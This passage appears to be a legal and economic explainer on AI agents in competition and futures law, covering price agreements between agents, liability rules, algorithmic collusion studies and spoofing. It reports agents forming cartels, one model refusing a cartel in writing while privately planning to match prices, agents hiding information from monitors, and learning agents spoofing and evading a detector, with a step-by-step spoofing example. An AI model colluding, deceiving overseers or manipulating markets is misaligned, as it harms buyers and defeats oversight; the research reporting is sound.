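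The keg deal fits neither description. No human agreed to the $140 price, but the agents explicitly did, proposing and accepting it in plain English. Agents also agreed on prices this way in Andon Labs' vending machine tests.

### Unread messages in Lithuania

The Court of Justice has dealt with companies that claimed not to have read a message. Dozens of Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared booking system called E-TURAS. On August 25, 2009, the director of the company that ran the system asked at least one agency by email to vote on cutting online discounts from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the administrator announced through the system's internal mail that discounts would be capped at 3% from 2 pm. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

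The Lithuanian competition authority decided that 30 agencies had taken part and fined all but the one that had reported the scheme. Some of those fined said they had never seen the message.

In its 2016 judgment, the court held that sending a message doesn't prove that anyone knew what was in it. A national court may presume that an agency knew if other evidence also suggests it did, but the agency must have a realistic chance to show that it didn't receive the message or didn't look at it. An agency that knew is presumed to have joined in. It can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that it publicly distanced itself, told the authorities or consistently gave bigger discounts. A clear objection to the administrator could be enough, since the agencies couldn't know who else had received the message.

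It is unclear how this applies when an AI agent opens every message a company receives. If the agent's reading counts as the company's own awareness, a deployer can't claim to have been unaware, as some of the travel agencies did. If it doesn't count, a company could let its agent read and act on rivals' proposals, and avoid liability because its staff never saw them. A court would probably try hard to avoid that result. The beer companies are also in a worse position than the travel agencies because their agents replied and accepted, while the travel agencies merely stayed silent.

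Distancing can also be deceptive. Claude Fable 5 refused a cartel invitation in writing while planning to match its rivals' prices. That refusal looks like the kind of objection that rebuts the presumption, but an authority that obtained the model's reasoning could answer that the company had still used what it learned.

### Is the agent an employee or a contractor?

Under EU law, a company is responsible for its employees' collusion even if senior managers knew nothing about it. Wolters Kluwer's *Liability for anti-competitive behaviour by your employees and outside contractors* explains that there is no "rogue employee" defense, and that the Commission has refused to treat employees' disobedience of instructions as a reason to reduce fines.

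The rule for outside contractors is less strict. It comes from *VM Remonts* (2016), a case about tenders to supply food to schools and nurseries in a Latvian municipality. One company hired outside lawyers to help with its bid, and they passed work to a subcontractor. The subcontractor was also preparing bids for two competitors without telling the company, and it used the company's prices to write them. According to the law firm Noerr, it set one rival's bid 5% below the company's and the other's a further 5% below that. The company faced liability for this scheme even though its own bid was the highest of the three.

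The Court of Justice held that a company answers for an independent contractor's collusion only in one of three situations:

- The contractor was really working under the company's direction or control.
- The company knew what the contractor and the competitors were trying to do, and intended to contribute to it.
- The company could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and was prepared to accept the risk.

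An AI agent looks more like an employee than a contractor. The court separated the two because a contractor sells its services on a market as an independent business, which software doesn't do. The deployer sets the agent's goal, gives it access to accounts and can switch it off. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, like an employee or a consultant working under its direction. On that view, the wholesaler is liable for the keg deal whether or not it could have foreseen it.

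A deployer that rents its agent from a developer might say that it has hired a contractor. That argument has some force if the developer hosts the agent, maintains it and decides how it behaves, and the case might then depend on whether the deployer could have foreseen what the agent did. The competition law scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, thinks that the foreseeability part of the test goes too far. A client that never sees its contractor at work could only guess what the contractor will do, whereas a firm that attends cartel meetings can predict what the other members will do.

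That objection is less convincing for AI agents, because people publish tests of them. A company that used Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 could have read about the cartels the model formed in the vending machine tests. It could hardly call collusion unforeseeable, though if it had taken serious precautions, it might still say that it hadn't accepted the risk.

### The American rule on employees

American law also holds companies responsible when employees collude in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. The leading case, *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), concerned a purchasing agent at the Hilton in Portland, Oregon. Hotels and other businesses in the city had formed an association to attract conventions. It asked suppliers for contributions, and the hotels agreed to favor the ones that paid. The hotel's manager and his assistant told the purchasing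 agent at least twice not to take part. The agent threatened a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business anyway, and later blamed personal anger at the supplier's representative.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction. The judges reasoned that antitrust violations usually serve a company's profits, and that a company can't escape liability by giving general instructions without enforcing them in proportion to the risk.

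A software purchasing agent resembles the Hilton's, but the Hilton's agent was a person who could join a conspiracy, and the company was liable for what that person had done. In the keg deal there is no human conspirator whose guilt can pass to the wholesaler.

A bar suing over the kegs would do better to treat the agent as a tool and its messages as the wholesaler's own. State laws on electronic transactions support this by analogy. If an agent can commit the wholesaler to buying 500 cases of tonic water under those laws, it is odd to say that the agent can't commit the wholesaler to a minimum price. The wholesaler would reply that those laws govern whether a deal is enforceable, not whether anybody made the "conscious commitment" that the Supreme Court described. A civil court would probably find an agreement, because it doesn't need proof of a guilty purpose when the conduct has harmed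 competition. A criminal court does need proof of intent, which is hard to find in a company whose staff knew nothing. Spoofing cases raise the same difficulty.

### What the authorities said in 2026

The most detailed American statement is *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech given on May 14, 2026, by Daniel Glad, the Justice Department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement. Glad said that when a conspirator uses an autonomous agent to coordinate with other conspirators or their agents, intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". A manager who knowingly used software to do what would be illegal in person gets no protection from it.

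That would cover the poster sellers if they had used agents, but it doesn't settle the keg deal, where the only human decision was to ask for good prices. Glad stressed that he was not previewing a charging theory or making law. DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026) also interprets the speech as being about principals who knew what they were using the agent for. In 2025, however, another department official, Roger Alford, warned of "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which software runs a cartel with no human involvement, according to Steptoe's *DOJ doubles down on algorithmic collusion*.

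In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked the public whether to issue new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Guidance on agents that negotiate with one another would be useful, because even an honest wholesaler may have reason to contact a rival, such as buying spare stock.

British regulators have gone further, though partly in consumer law. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied it. The law firm Bristows cites this in advice about pricing agents. The guidance concerns how firms treat consumers, so it doesn't decide a cartel case, but the CMA would have trouble explaining why the same agent should be treated like an employee under consumer law but not under competition law.

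Five days earlier, the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) had warned that advanced systems told to maximize profits may learn to coordinate without any human intending it, but it did not say who would be liable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* reports that a later CMA paper also identifies a risk of collusion between agents whose human users have agreed nothing, and the firm rates that risk as high for businesses. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025) lists agentic AI and the attribution of liability as subjects for future research.

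### Does it help to forbid collusion?

The wholesaler could have instructed its agent never to discuss prices with competitors, which would probably have made the keg deal less likely. The CMA suggests putting explicit anti-collusion constraints in the instructions of pricing systems that use language models, and testing how the systems respond to different wordings.

If the agent colludes anyway, the instruction gives the company little protection, since neither the EU rule on employees nor *Hilton* excuses an employer because it forbade the conduct. The instruction would be most useful to a sales director under criminal investigation, as evidence that he or she never wanted a cartel. It could also help a deployer that persuades a European court to treat its agent as a contractor, by showing that the deployer wasn't prepared to accept the risk of collusion.

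American prosecutors also look at how seriously a company took compliance. Since November 2024 their guidelines have included questions about whether it assesses the antitrust risk of new technology, including AI, and whether it involves compliance staff when introducing a new tool. A wholesaler that wrote one sentence and never tested the agent would have poor answers, and, as Glad points out, blaming the model would lead to further questions.

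Checking the messages may not be enough either. The CMA cites experiments by Motwani and colleagues in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather, which a manager skimming the log for the word "price" would have missed.

Suppose somebody at the wholesaler does find the keg messages in August. If the company keeps charging $140, it can no longer say that nobody knew. It needs to withdraw clearly from the deal and decide quickly whether to report it, because only the first company to come forward can expect full immunity. One of its own employees may also report the deal first. The Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower $1 million in January 2026, and the CMA offers up to £250,000. Glad pointed out that engineers, data scientists and product managers can often see how an algorithmic arrangement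 works, so there are more potential informants than in a traditional cartel.

An American company that reports first and helps the victims with their case also pays only single damages on its own sales. In the rigged tenders, the $80 supplier would owe the hospital group $30,000 instead of facing a claim for $150,000.

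## Is it illegal if agents keep prices high without agreeing?

Keeping prices high without an agreement is usually legal. Suppose the three beer wholesalers' agents had never exchanged a message, and each had kept its kegs at $140 because it predicted that the others would do the same. The bars would have paid as much as they did under the cartel, but the wholesalers would probably have broken no competition law in the United States or the European Union. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high by watching and responding to one another, without an agreement.

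The risk is higher when rivals use the same pricing software, particularly if it draws on private data from all of them. American courts have ruled on several such cases, which are the closest thing to a precedent for rivals whose agents run on the same AI model.

### How high prices last

Suppose each of the three wholesalers earns $10,000 a month while they all charge $140. If one drops its price to $130, it takes most of the customers and earns $18,000 that month. The others then cut their prices too, and all three earn $4,000 a month from then on.

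Undercutting therefore gains $8,000 once and costs $6,000 in every later month. Whether it pays depends on how much the wholesaler values next month's profit compared with this month's, which economists express as a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.9, a dollar next month is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar the month after is worth 81 cents. Keeping the price high is no worse than undercutting if the weight is at least (18 − 10) / (18 − 4), or about 0.57.

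| Weight on the next month | Value today of keeping the price high | Value today of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $14,300 | $19,700 |
| About 0.57 | $23,300 | $23,300 |
| 0.90 | $100,000 | $54,000 |

A company that expects to be selling beer next month has a weight close to 1, so it passes this test easily. In real markets, the weight needed is often higher. If the rivals take two months to notice the lower price, the undercutter earns $18,000 in each of those months, and the weight needed rises to about 0.76. If instead more sellers share the market, so that each earns only $6,000 at the high price, it rises to about 0.86.

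Software makes undercutting easier to spot. If an agent checks its rivals' prices every hour, a seller who undercuts it gets only about an hour of extra sales. The arithmetic explains why high prices can last, but not how sellers reach them. Low prices can last too, if every seller expects the others to keep charging them. Human sellers often need to talk to get from low prices to high ones, and competition law forbids them from doing so. Researchers wanted to know whether software could raise prices without talking.

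### What the experiments found

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. Each algorithm learned by trial and error which prices were most profitable, given what all the sellers had charged in the previous round. The algorithms could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate, but they still earned roughly 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made. When the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut the other, the other cut its price in response, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds.

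Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect at German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at local monopolies. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. In an early version of the study, that increase was 28%. It took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

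*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that those early algorithms often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them. Few companies would let a program experiment with their prices for hundreds of thousands of rounds. A language model needs no such training and takes its instructions in plain English. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices against each other. The agents soon settled above the competitive level, although their instructions mentioned only long-run profit. Wording that looked harmless affected prices, and agents charged less when their instructions pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales.

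Language models can also avoid competing by choosing different products. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms run by language models divided a market among themselves without communicating directly. It also cites Affonso's work on a variation in which an online platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. A bar that sends an agent to buy its beer could overpay because of those biases even if the wholesalers compete.

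Some economists doubt that all of this is collusion. *Collusion by Mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) attributes some of the high prices in simulations to algorithms that stop experimenting before they learn that undercutting would be more profitable. Buyers still overpay, but no system of reward and punishment keeps these prices high, and a better algorithm might compete harder.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also raises the problem that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Real companies use different models, private instructions and different data, and update them at different times. These differences could matter. In the keg example, if two of the agents put a weight of 0.9 on next month and the third puts only 0.5 on it because it has a sales target to hit this month, the third will undercut the others and the high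 price will collapse.

The German study is the best evidence that something like this happens outside a laboratory, but it covers an older kind of software selling a very uniform product. The evidence for language models still comes mostly from simulations.

### Why parallel pricing is lawful

Sellers that watch one another and reach the same price have not made the agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires, even if each knows the others are doing the same. American lawyers call this conscious parallelism.

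One reason for tolerating high prices that sellers maintain without an agreement is that a judge would struggle to write an order against them. If a wholesaler has been sending messages to rivals, the judge can order it to stop. If it has only been reading their price lists, the judge would have to order it to ignore those prices, which no sensible seller would do, or decide what a keg should cost. This objection is weaker when software sets the price, because an expert can test how the program reacts to a competitor's discount and a judge could order the company to change the program. But Section 1 still requires an agreement, even when a judge could easily write the order.

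Customers who suspect a secret agreement can rely on circumstantial evidence, but they need more than matching prices. Courts look for "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. An AI agent's log could contain evidence of these factors. For example, if Claude Fable 5's rivals also kept their prices up, a customer could cite its private plan to match their prices and argue that it had accepted their cartel invitation by its conduct.

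European law leads to a similar result. A concerted practice requires some contact between the firms, and the Court of Justice has long accepted that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation for them. The European Commission could instead argue that the firms jointly dominate the market and have abused their position, but a high price alone is rarely enough. US and European authorities therefore deal with tacit collusion mainly by blocking mergers that would make it easier.

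### The hotels that shared a pricing program

Many competitors buy their pricing software from the same company, and their customers have argued that this company acts as a cartel organizer. Lawyers call such an arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The software company is the hub and the competitors are the spokes, but there must also be a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors.

The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on this kind of software, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Casino hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had all licensed a program from Cendyn that recommended room rates at least once a day. Hotels could let the program post their prices automatically, and Cendyn advertised that customers accepted 90% of its recommendations. Guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the program. The trial judge found too few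 facts to support this, and the guests dropped the claim on appeal. They argued instead that each hotel's license was itself an agreement, and that the licenses together had raised prices.

The judges accepted that a license is an agreement but found that these licenses did not restrain competition for hotel rooms. The licenses required Cendyn to supply software and the hotels to pay for it, but did not stop a hotel from charging less or using a different program. The hotels also had as much reason to compete as before, because each could still gain by taking guests from the others. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for a late checkout, but they would still be rivals.

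Two footnotes limit the ruling. The guests had not claimed that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the judges wrote that such a claim might change the analysis. They also did not decide how the law applies when a company hands over its pricing completely and is bound by someone else's decisions. On April 20, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*.

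Three months later another appeals court, the Third Circuit, allowed a case about the same software to go ahead. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), guests of Atlantic City casino hotels did claim that Cendyn combined the hotels' private data on prices and occupancy and used it to advise all of them, and that the hotels knew this. According to the complaint, Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode its recommendations, and one of its executives had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

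The economics of casinos supported the guests' case. A casino hotel has an extra reason to fill its rooms, because the people who stay there also gamble. In 2017 gambling brought in about 72% of the Atlantic City casino industry's revenue and rooms only 11%. Yet according to the complaint, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The judges could think of no explanation except collusion. They also gave little weight to the hotels' power to override the program, because competitors can agree to fix prices even if they sometimes charge something else.

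Willkie's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) says the result arguably splits the appeals courts, which would make Supreme Court review more likely. The two decisions are easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest. As Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* points out, the Las Vegas guests had abandoned the hub-and-spoke claim that the Atlantic City guests won on. The Atlantic City ruling also took the guests' allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, so the guests still have to prove that Cendyn's software combines the hotels' data.

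### RealPage and the landlords' data

The largest of these disputes also centered on private data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants began suing in 2022, claiming that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their leases, prices and occupancy, and that RealPage used it to push rents above the competitive level. RealPage denies this, saying that customers are free to reject its recommendations and that the software can recommend lowering rents as well as raising them.

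Private data matters because an advertised rent doesn't show what the tenant actually pays or how many apartments are empty. A landlord who secretly offers two months free is undercutting competitors, who may not notice for a long time if they see only public prices. In the keg example, cutting the delay in noticing from two months to one lowered the weight needed to sustain high prices from 0.76 to 0.57. A landlord who is confident that nobody is secretly undercutting also has less reason to do it first.

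The landlords have mostly settled. In October 2025, 26 of them agreed to pay $141.8 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the country's largest landlord (Rico, 2025, *America's landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers nationwide*). Multifamily Dive reported a second group of settlements with 11 landlords in May 2026. The court has approved settlements totaling nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website does not list RealPage among the settling defendants (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). No court has decided whether the landlords or RealPage broke the law.

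The Justice Department sued separately and settled with RealPage in November 2025. According to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the settlement bars RealPage from feeding its software current private data from competing landlords, but allows data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease. RealPage also accepts a court-approved monitor. A later Justice Department document refers to the judgment as entered.

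RealPage paid no penalty and admitted nothing, and the parties agreed that nobody could use the judgment as evidence against it, so the settlement does little for tenants who want compensation. The 12-month rule may also leave the software with useful data. Year-old leases from every large landlord in a city could still show how far rents can rise before tenants leave, but they would not reveal who is offering discounts this week, which is the information rivals most need to discourage undercutting. RealPage has presented the outcome as an endorsement. In the company's announcement, one of its lawyers said the department had been willing to "bless the legality" of its product changes.

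The ten states that had joined the federal lawsuit were not part of the RealPage settlement (Fortune, 2025). States have also made their own deals with landlords. Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and in June 2026 a judge approved another $7 million settlement between nine states and the landlord LivCor (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

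A settlement in the meat industry shows that the safe age for shared data depends on the market. Agri Stats collected prices, costs and output from chicken, turkey and pork companies and sold reports back to them. The Justice Department treated this exchange as a violation in itself, not merely as evidence of price fixing. Under the settlement proposed in May 2026, Agri Stats must stop selling sales reports that only producers can see. According to Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026), its other reports must generally use data that is at least 45 days old on average and comes from at least three companies, with none supplying more than 70%. The law firm warns that averaging data and removing names does not make an exchange lawful.

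### New laws in California and New York

California and New York both passed laws on pricing software in October 2025. California's AB 325 applies to every industry and took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to recommend or influence a price.

The definition is broader than the prohibitions. It is illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce somebody into adopting the price it recommends. Three wholesalers who separately choose the same program and are free to ignore it have done neither. The most important change may be that a customer suing under California's competition statute no longer has to include facts in the complaint that tend to rule out independent action, although the complaint must still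 make an agreement plausible. More cases will probably get far enough for the customer to see the defendants' records, which in a dispute over AI agents would include the agents' logs.

New York's law covers only residential rents but goes further. A landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyzes rental data from two or more owners, even if the data is public. Tenants don't have to prove that the landlords agreed with one another in the ordinary sense. A landlord could therefore break the law by using the kind of software that the Las Vegas hotels used lawfully.

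RealPage sued New York's attorney general in November 2025, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech based on its content and who is speaking. It asked the court to block the law while the case continues, and briefs on that request were due at the end of February 2026. The state can reply that it regulates how landlords set prices, which is commercial conduct. If a price recommendation is protected speech, states will find it harder to restrict software that only gives advice, in rental housing and in other markets. An AI agent that sets the price itself would be harder to defend this way, because it does more than give advice.

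### When rivals use the same AI model

Only a few companies build the most capable language models, so several competing wholesalers could easily use the same one for their agents. Those agents might then make similar decisions given similar facts. The experiments with identical agents are most relevant to such a market, since one of the main doubts about those experiments is that real competitors use different software. If each wholesaler chose the model independently, though, the result is still parallel conduct.

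In the simplest case, each agent sees only public prices and its own company's records, which resembles the Las Vegas hotels and their imaginary market researcher. The judges in the Atlantic City case were much more suspicious of pricing software, but even they distinguished it from competitors merely using the same spreadsheet formulas. According to Holland & Knight (2026), courts in earlier cases dismissed claims when customers could not allege that the software relied on pooled confidential information from competitors.

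The legal position changes if the developer lets information pass between customers. Suppose a software company builds a pricing agent for drinks wholesalers on top of a general model, and improves it every night using all its customers' sales records. No wholesaler sees another's data, but each one's prices now depend on the others' data. If the wholesalers know this, the arrangement looks much like the one alleged in Atlantic City. It would look worse if the software company advertised the agent as a way to avoid price wars.

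Full automation also weakens one of the hotels' best arguments in the Las Vegas case, which was that they could reject a price recommendation. The judges relied partly on that freedom. A company whose agent posts prices without approval has less control in practice, although it can still change the agent's instructions or switch it off. A court might treat this as the binding delegation that the Ninth Circuit left open, or it might treat the agent as the company's own tool, which would mean the company had delegated nothing to a third party. The second view seems more consistent with how the law treats agents elsewhere, but it is less convincing if the software company hosts the agent and decides how it sets prices.

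A company can't settle the matter permanently when it signs the contract. The Atlantic City judges noted that AI tools adapt to new data, so collusion could begin long after competitors start using a program. A wholesaler that adopted a harmless pricing agent in January could be using one that relies on its competitors' records by June. It would make sense to get the developer's written promise to keep each customer's data separate, and to check again whenever the product changes.

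## Can there be spoofing when no person meant to cancel the orders?

If no person meant to cancel the orders, there is probably no spoofing under the American statute that bans it in the futures markets. The statute defines spoofing by what the trader intended, and an AI agent can learn the tactic without anyone at the company intending it or even noticing. The answer changes once someone there finds out and lets the agent continue.

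The drinks wholesaler has this problem with the large sell orders that its agent placed and canceled in orange juice futures.

### How spoofing makes money

An exchange's order book lists the orders waiting to trade. The best bid is the highest price a waiting buyer will pay, and the best offer is the lowest price a waiting seller will accept. Suppose the best bid for a futures contract is 100.00 and the best offer is 100.03, with 100 contracts waiting at each price. A one-point move is worth $1,000 a contract.

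A trader who buys at 100.00 and sells at 100.03 earns the difference. Honest market makers try to do this all day, but they have to wait for somebody to accept their bid and then somebody else to accept their offer. The price may move against them between the two trades, and a spoofer reduces that risk by shortening the wait.

1. The trader bids for 10 contracts at 100.00 and then offers 400 at 100.03. The book now shows 500 contracts for sale and only 110 wanted.
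2. Other traders, many of them using software that watches the book, expect the price to fall. They hurry to sell at 100.00, and the trader buys 10 contracts from them.
3. The trader cancels the offer of 400.
4. The trader reverses the trick by offering the 10 contracts at 100.03 and bidding for 400 at 100.00. Other traders now expect a rise and buy the 10 contracts, and the trader cancels the large bid.

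The profit is $300 (0.03 × $1,000 × 10). But leaving the large orders in place is risky. If somebody had bought all 400 contracts at 100.03 and the price had then risen by 0.01, the trader would have lost $4,000.

*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, examines how traders behave when the order book is imbalanced. It measures the imbalance as the volume at the best bid minus the volume at the best offer, divided by the total, and calls a book sell-heavy when the figure is below −1/3. In the example, the first trick moves it from 0 to about −0.64. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, orders to sell Apple shares immediately arrived about 0.61 times a second when the book was sell-heavy and 0.18 times a second when it was balanced. Some of those sell-heavy books must have reflected real selling pressure, so a fake order might have less effect than these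 rates suggest, but the difference shows why a trader would try one.

### What the statutes require

Congress banned spoofing in the futures markets in 2010, in section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act. For shares and other securities, the government relies on two older and more general rules against manipulation in the Securities Exchange Act.

| Rule | What it prohibits | State of mind |
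|---|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5)(C) | Bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution | Intent to cancel; a criminal case also requires a knowing violation |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions that creates active trading in a security or moves its price | The purpose of getting others to buy or sell |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b), with Rule 10b-5 | Manipulative or deceptive devices | Scienter, which appeals courts generally take to include recklessness in civil cases; a crime must be willful |

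The futures ban also covers conduct that is "of the character of" spoofing. A prosecutor might argue that this includes any orders that look like spoofing, whatever anyone intended. The leading appeal decision makes that argument difficult, because the judges treated the words about intent as the definition of spoofing, not an example of it.

### Coscia's decoys

That decision concerned Michael Coscia, a futures trader who commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Judge Ripple, 2017) describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia's software offered five contracts at slightly above the market price, then placed large buy orders at rising prices just below that offer. Once the five contracts had sold, it showed 184 for sale, which let it buy five back at a lower price. The cycle took about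 two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and pump the market. The programs canceled the large orders when a set time had passed (usually milliseconds), when somebody filled part of one, or when the small orders had filled completely. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones.

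A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Coscia argued on appeal that the statute was too vague because high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and nothing in the statute distinguished him from them. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected this argument in August 2017. The judges found that Coscia already intended to cancel his large orders when he placed them, whereas a lawful trader may cancel an order because of something that happens later.

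The court allowed the jury to infer this intention from circumstantial evidence and said that no one piece had to be conclusive. But the jury also had Park's account of what Coscia had asked for.

### The programmer the jury did not convict

Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who spoofed the E-mini S&P 500 futures market. The software's main feature kept Sarao's large orders at the back of the queue. In the worked example, it would keep the 400 contracts behind the 100 already on offer, so other traders would be less likely to buy the 400 before the trader canceled. Sarao paid $24,200 for the software and used it to make more than $1 million on spoofed trades. According to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and two counts of spoofing.

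Thakkar had not traded, so the spoofing counts depended on whether he had knowingly helped Sarao, who had pleaded guilty and testified at the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions* reported Thakkar's defense that the software had legitimate uses, such as automatically canceling orders that don't fill at once, on exchanges that don't offer this as an order type.

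The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial because there was no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. The jury couldn't agree on the spoofing counts, and Perkins Coie noted reports that ten of the twelve jurors favored acquittal. In April 2019 the government decided not to retry him.

A hung jury sets no precedent, but the case shows that the software by itself proves little, because Thakkar would have written the same code whether or not he knew what Sarao planned to do with it. Coscia's case depended on what he had asked his programmer for, and Thakkar's on what he knew about his customer. When an agent develops the same behavior during training, there may be no such request or customer.

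### Agents that learn to manipulate

The clearest evidence that an AI agent can spoof when no person meant to cancel the orders comes from reinforcement learning, the same kind of trial and error that taught simulated sellers to keep prices high. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained such an agent in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders, rewarding it for profit minus a small fee for every message to the exchange. The agent could buy at once, place bids just below the market price, cancel them, sell, or do nothing. Byrd also trained a detector to recognize spoofing from sequences of 20 actions and give each trader a score between 0 and 1.

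| Trader | Average daily profit | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | $517 | 0.000 |
| Fixed spoofing strategy | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learning agent that could only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
| Learning agent with every action available | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| The same agent, steered away from actions the detector disliked | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The unrestricted agent learned to spoof after ten simulated days of training, although nobody had told it to. It made its money mainly from ten fast traders that watched the order book. It occasionally lost very large amounts, probably when another trader filled its decoy orders. The experiment made spoofing fairly easy for the agent to discover, because Byrd had already checked that the available actions allowed profitable spoofing. Real traders might also be harder to fool than simulated ones that react to the order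 book in a fixed way.

Cartea and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out when spoofing would be the best strategy for a market maker whose algorithm has no separate spoofing action. The algorithm balances profit against the risk of holding too much stock. The more of that risk it is set to tolerate, the more often the best strategy involves spoofing. For every Nasdaq stock they examined, some level of risk tolerance made spoofing optimal. A good enough learning algorithm with that tolerance would eventually learn to spoof in the model, but this doesn't show that any real firm's algorithm has done so.

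They also found cases in which the algorithm would benefit if somebody filled the large order, because it could then reverse the trade quickly at a profit. A human trader who would welcome a fill could plausibly argue that he or she never intended to cancel the order. The order would still mislead other traders, but it might not be spoofing as Congress defined it.

Some manipulation involves no canceled orders. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent in a simulated market where small trades move the price more per unit than large ones. With their settings, 20 purchases of one unit each raise the price about 15 times as much as a single sale of 20 units lowers it. The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the end. This was profitable when prices were moderately volatile, and the agent beat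 a method that was given the right market model but had to estimate its details from data. When prices were very volatile, no method reliably made a profit.

The researchers' reward formula pushed the agent toward buying first. When they reversed a sign in it, the agent sold first instead, so the result is weaker evidence than Byrd's that profit alone leads to manipulation. If a company's agent traded like this, the spoofing ban wouldn't apply, because every order was meant to be filled. Prosecutors would have to use the more general rules on manipulation.

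*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes another example, a 2023 experiment by Shearer and colleagues. They trained an agent to maximize profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a reference price that other people rely on.

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews several of these studies and concludes that spoofing by agents, inadvertent or otherwise, "arises often". One of its examples is a model that learned to disguise spoofing as ordinary market making. Byrd explains that the researchers trained this model against a detector so that it would learn to evade detection, which makes the example less alarming.

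It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, which companies now use to trade. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers one service on which 3,505 agents traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models simulated trading accounts and a program that rejected orders if they broke the market's rules or the account couldn't cover them. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable and Kimi K3 all had more of their orders rejected when told to maximize profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules. That simulation had no order book, so the models could not spoof. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) simulated an order book and found no spoofing-type alerts in 1,680 sessions in which language models carried out ordinary trading tasks.

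### How a company acquires criminal intent

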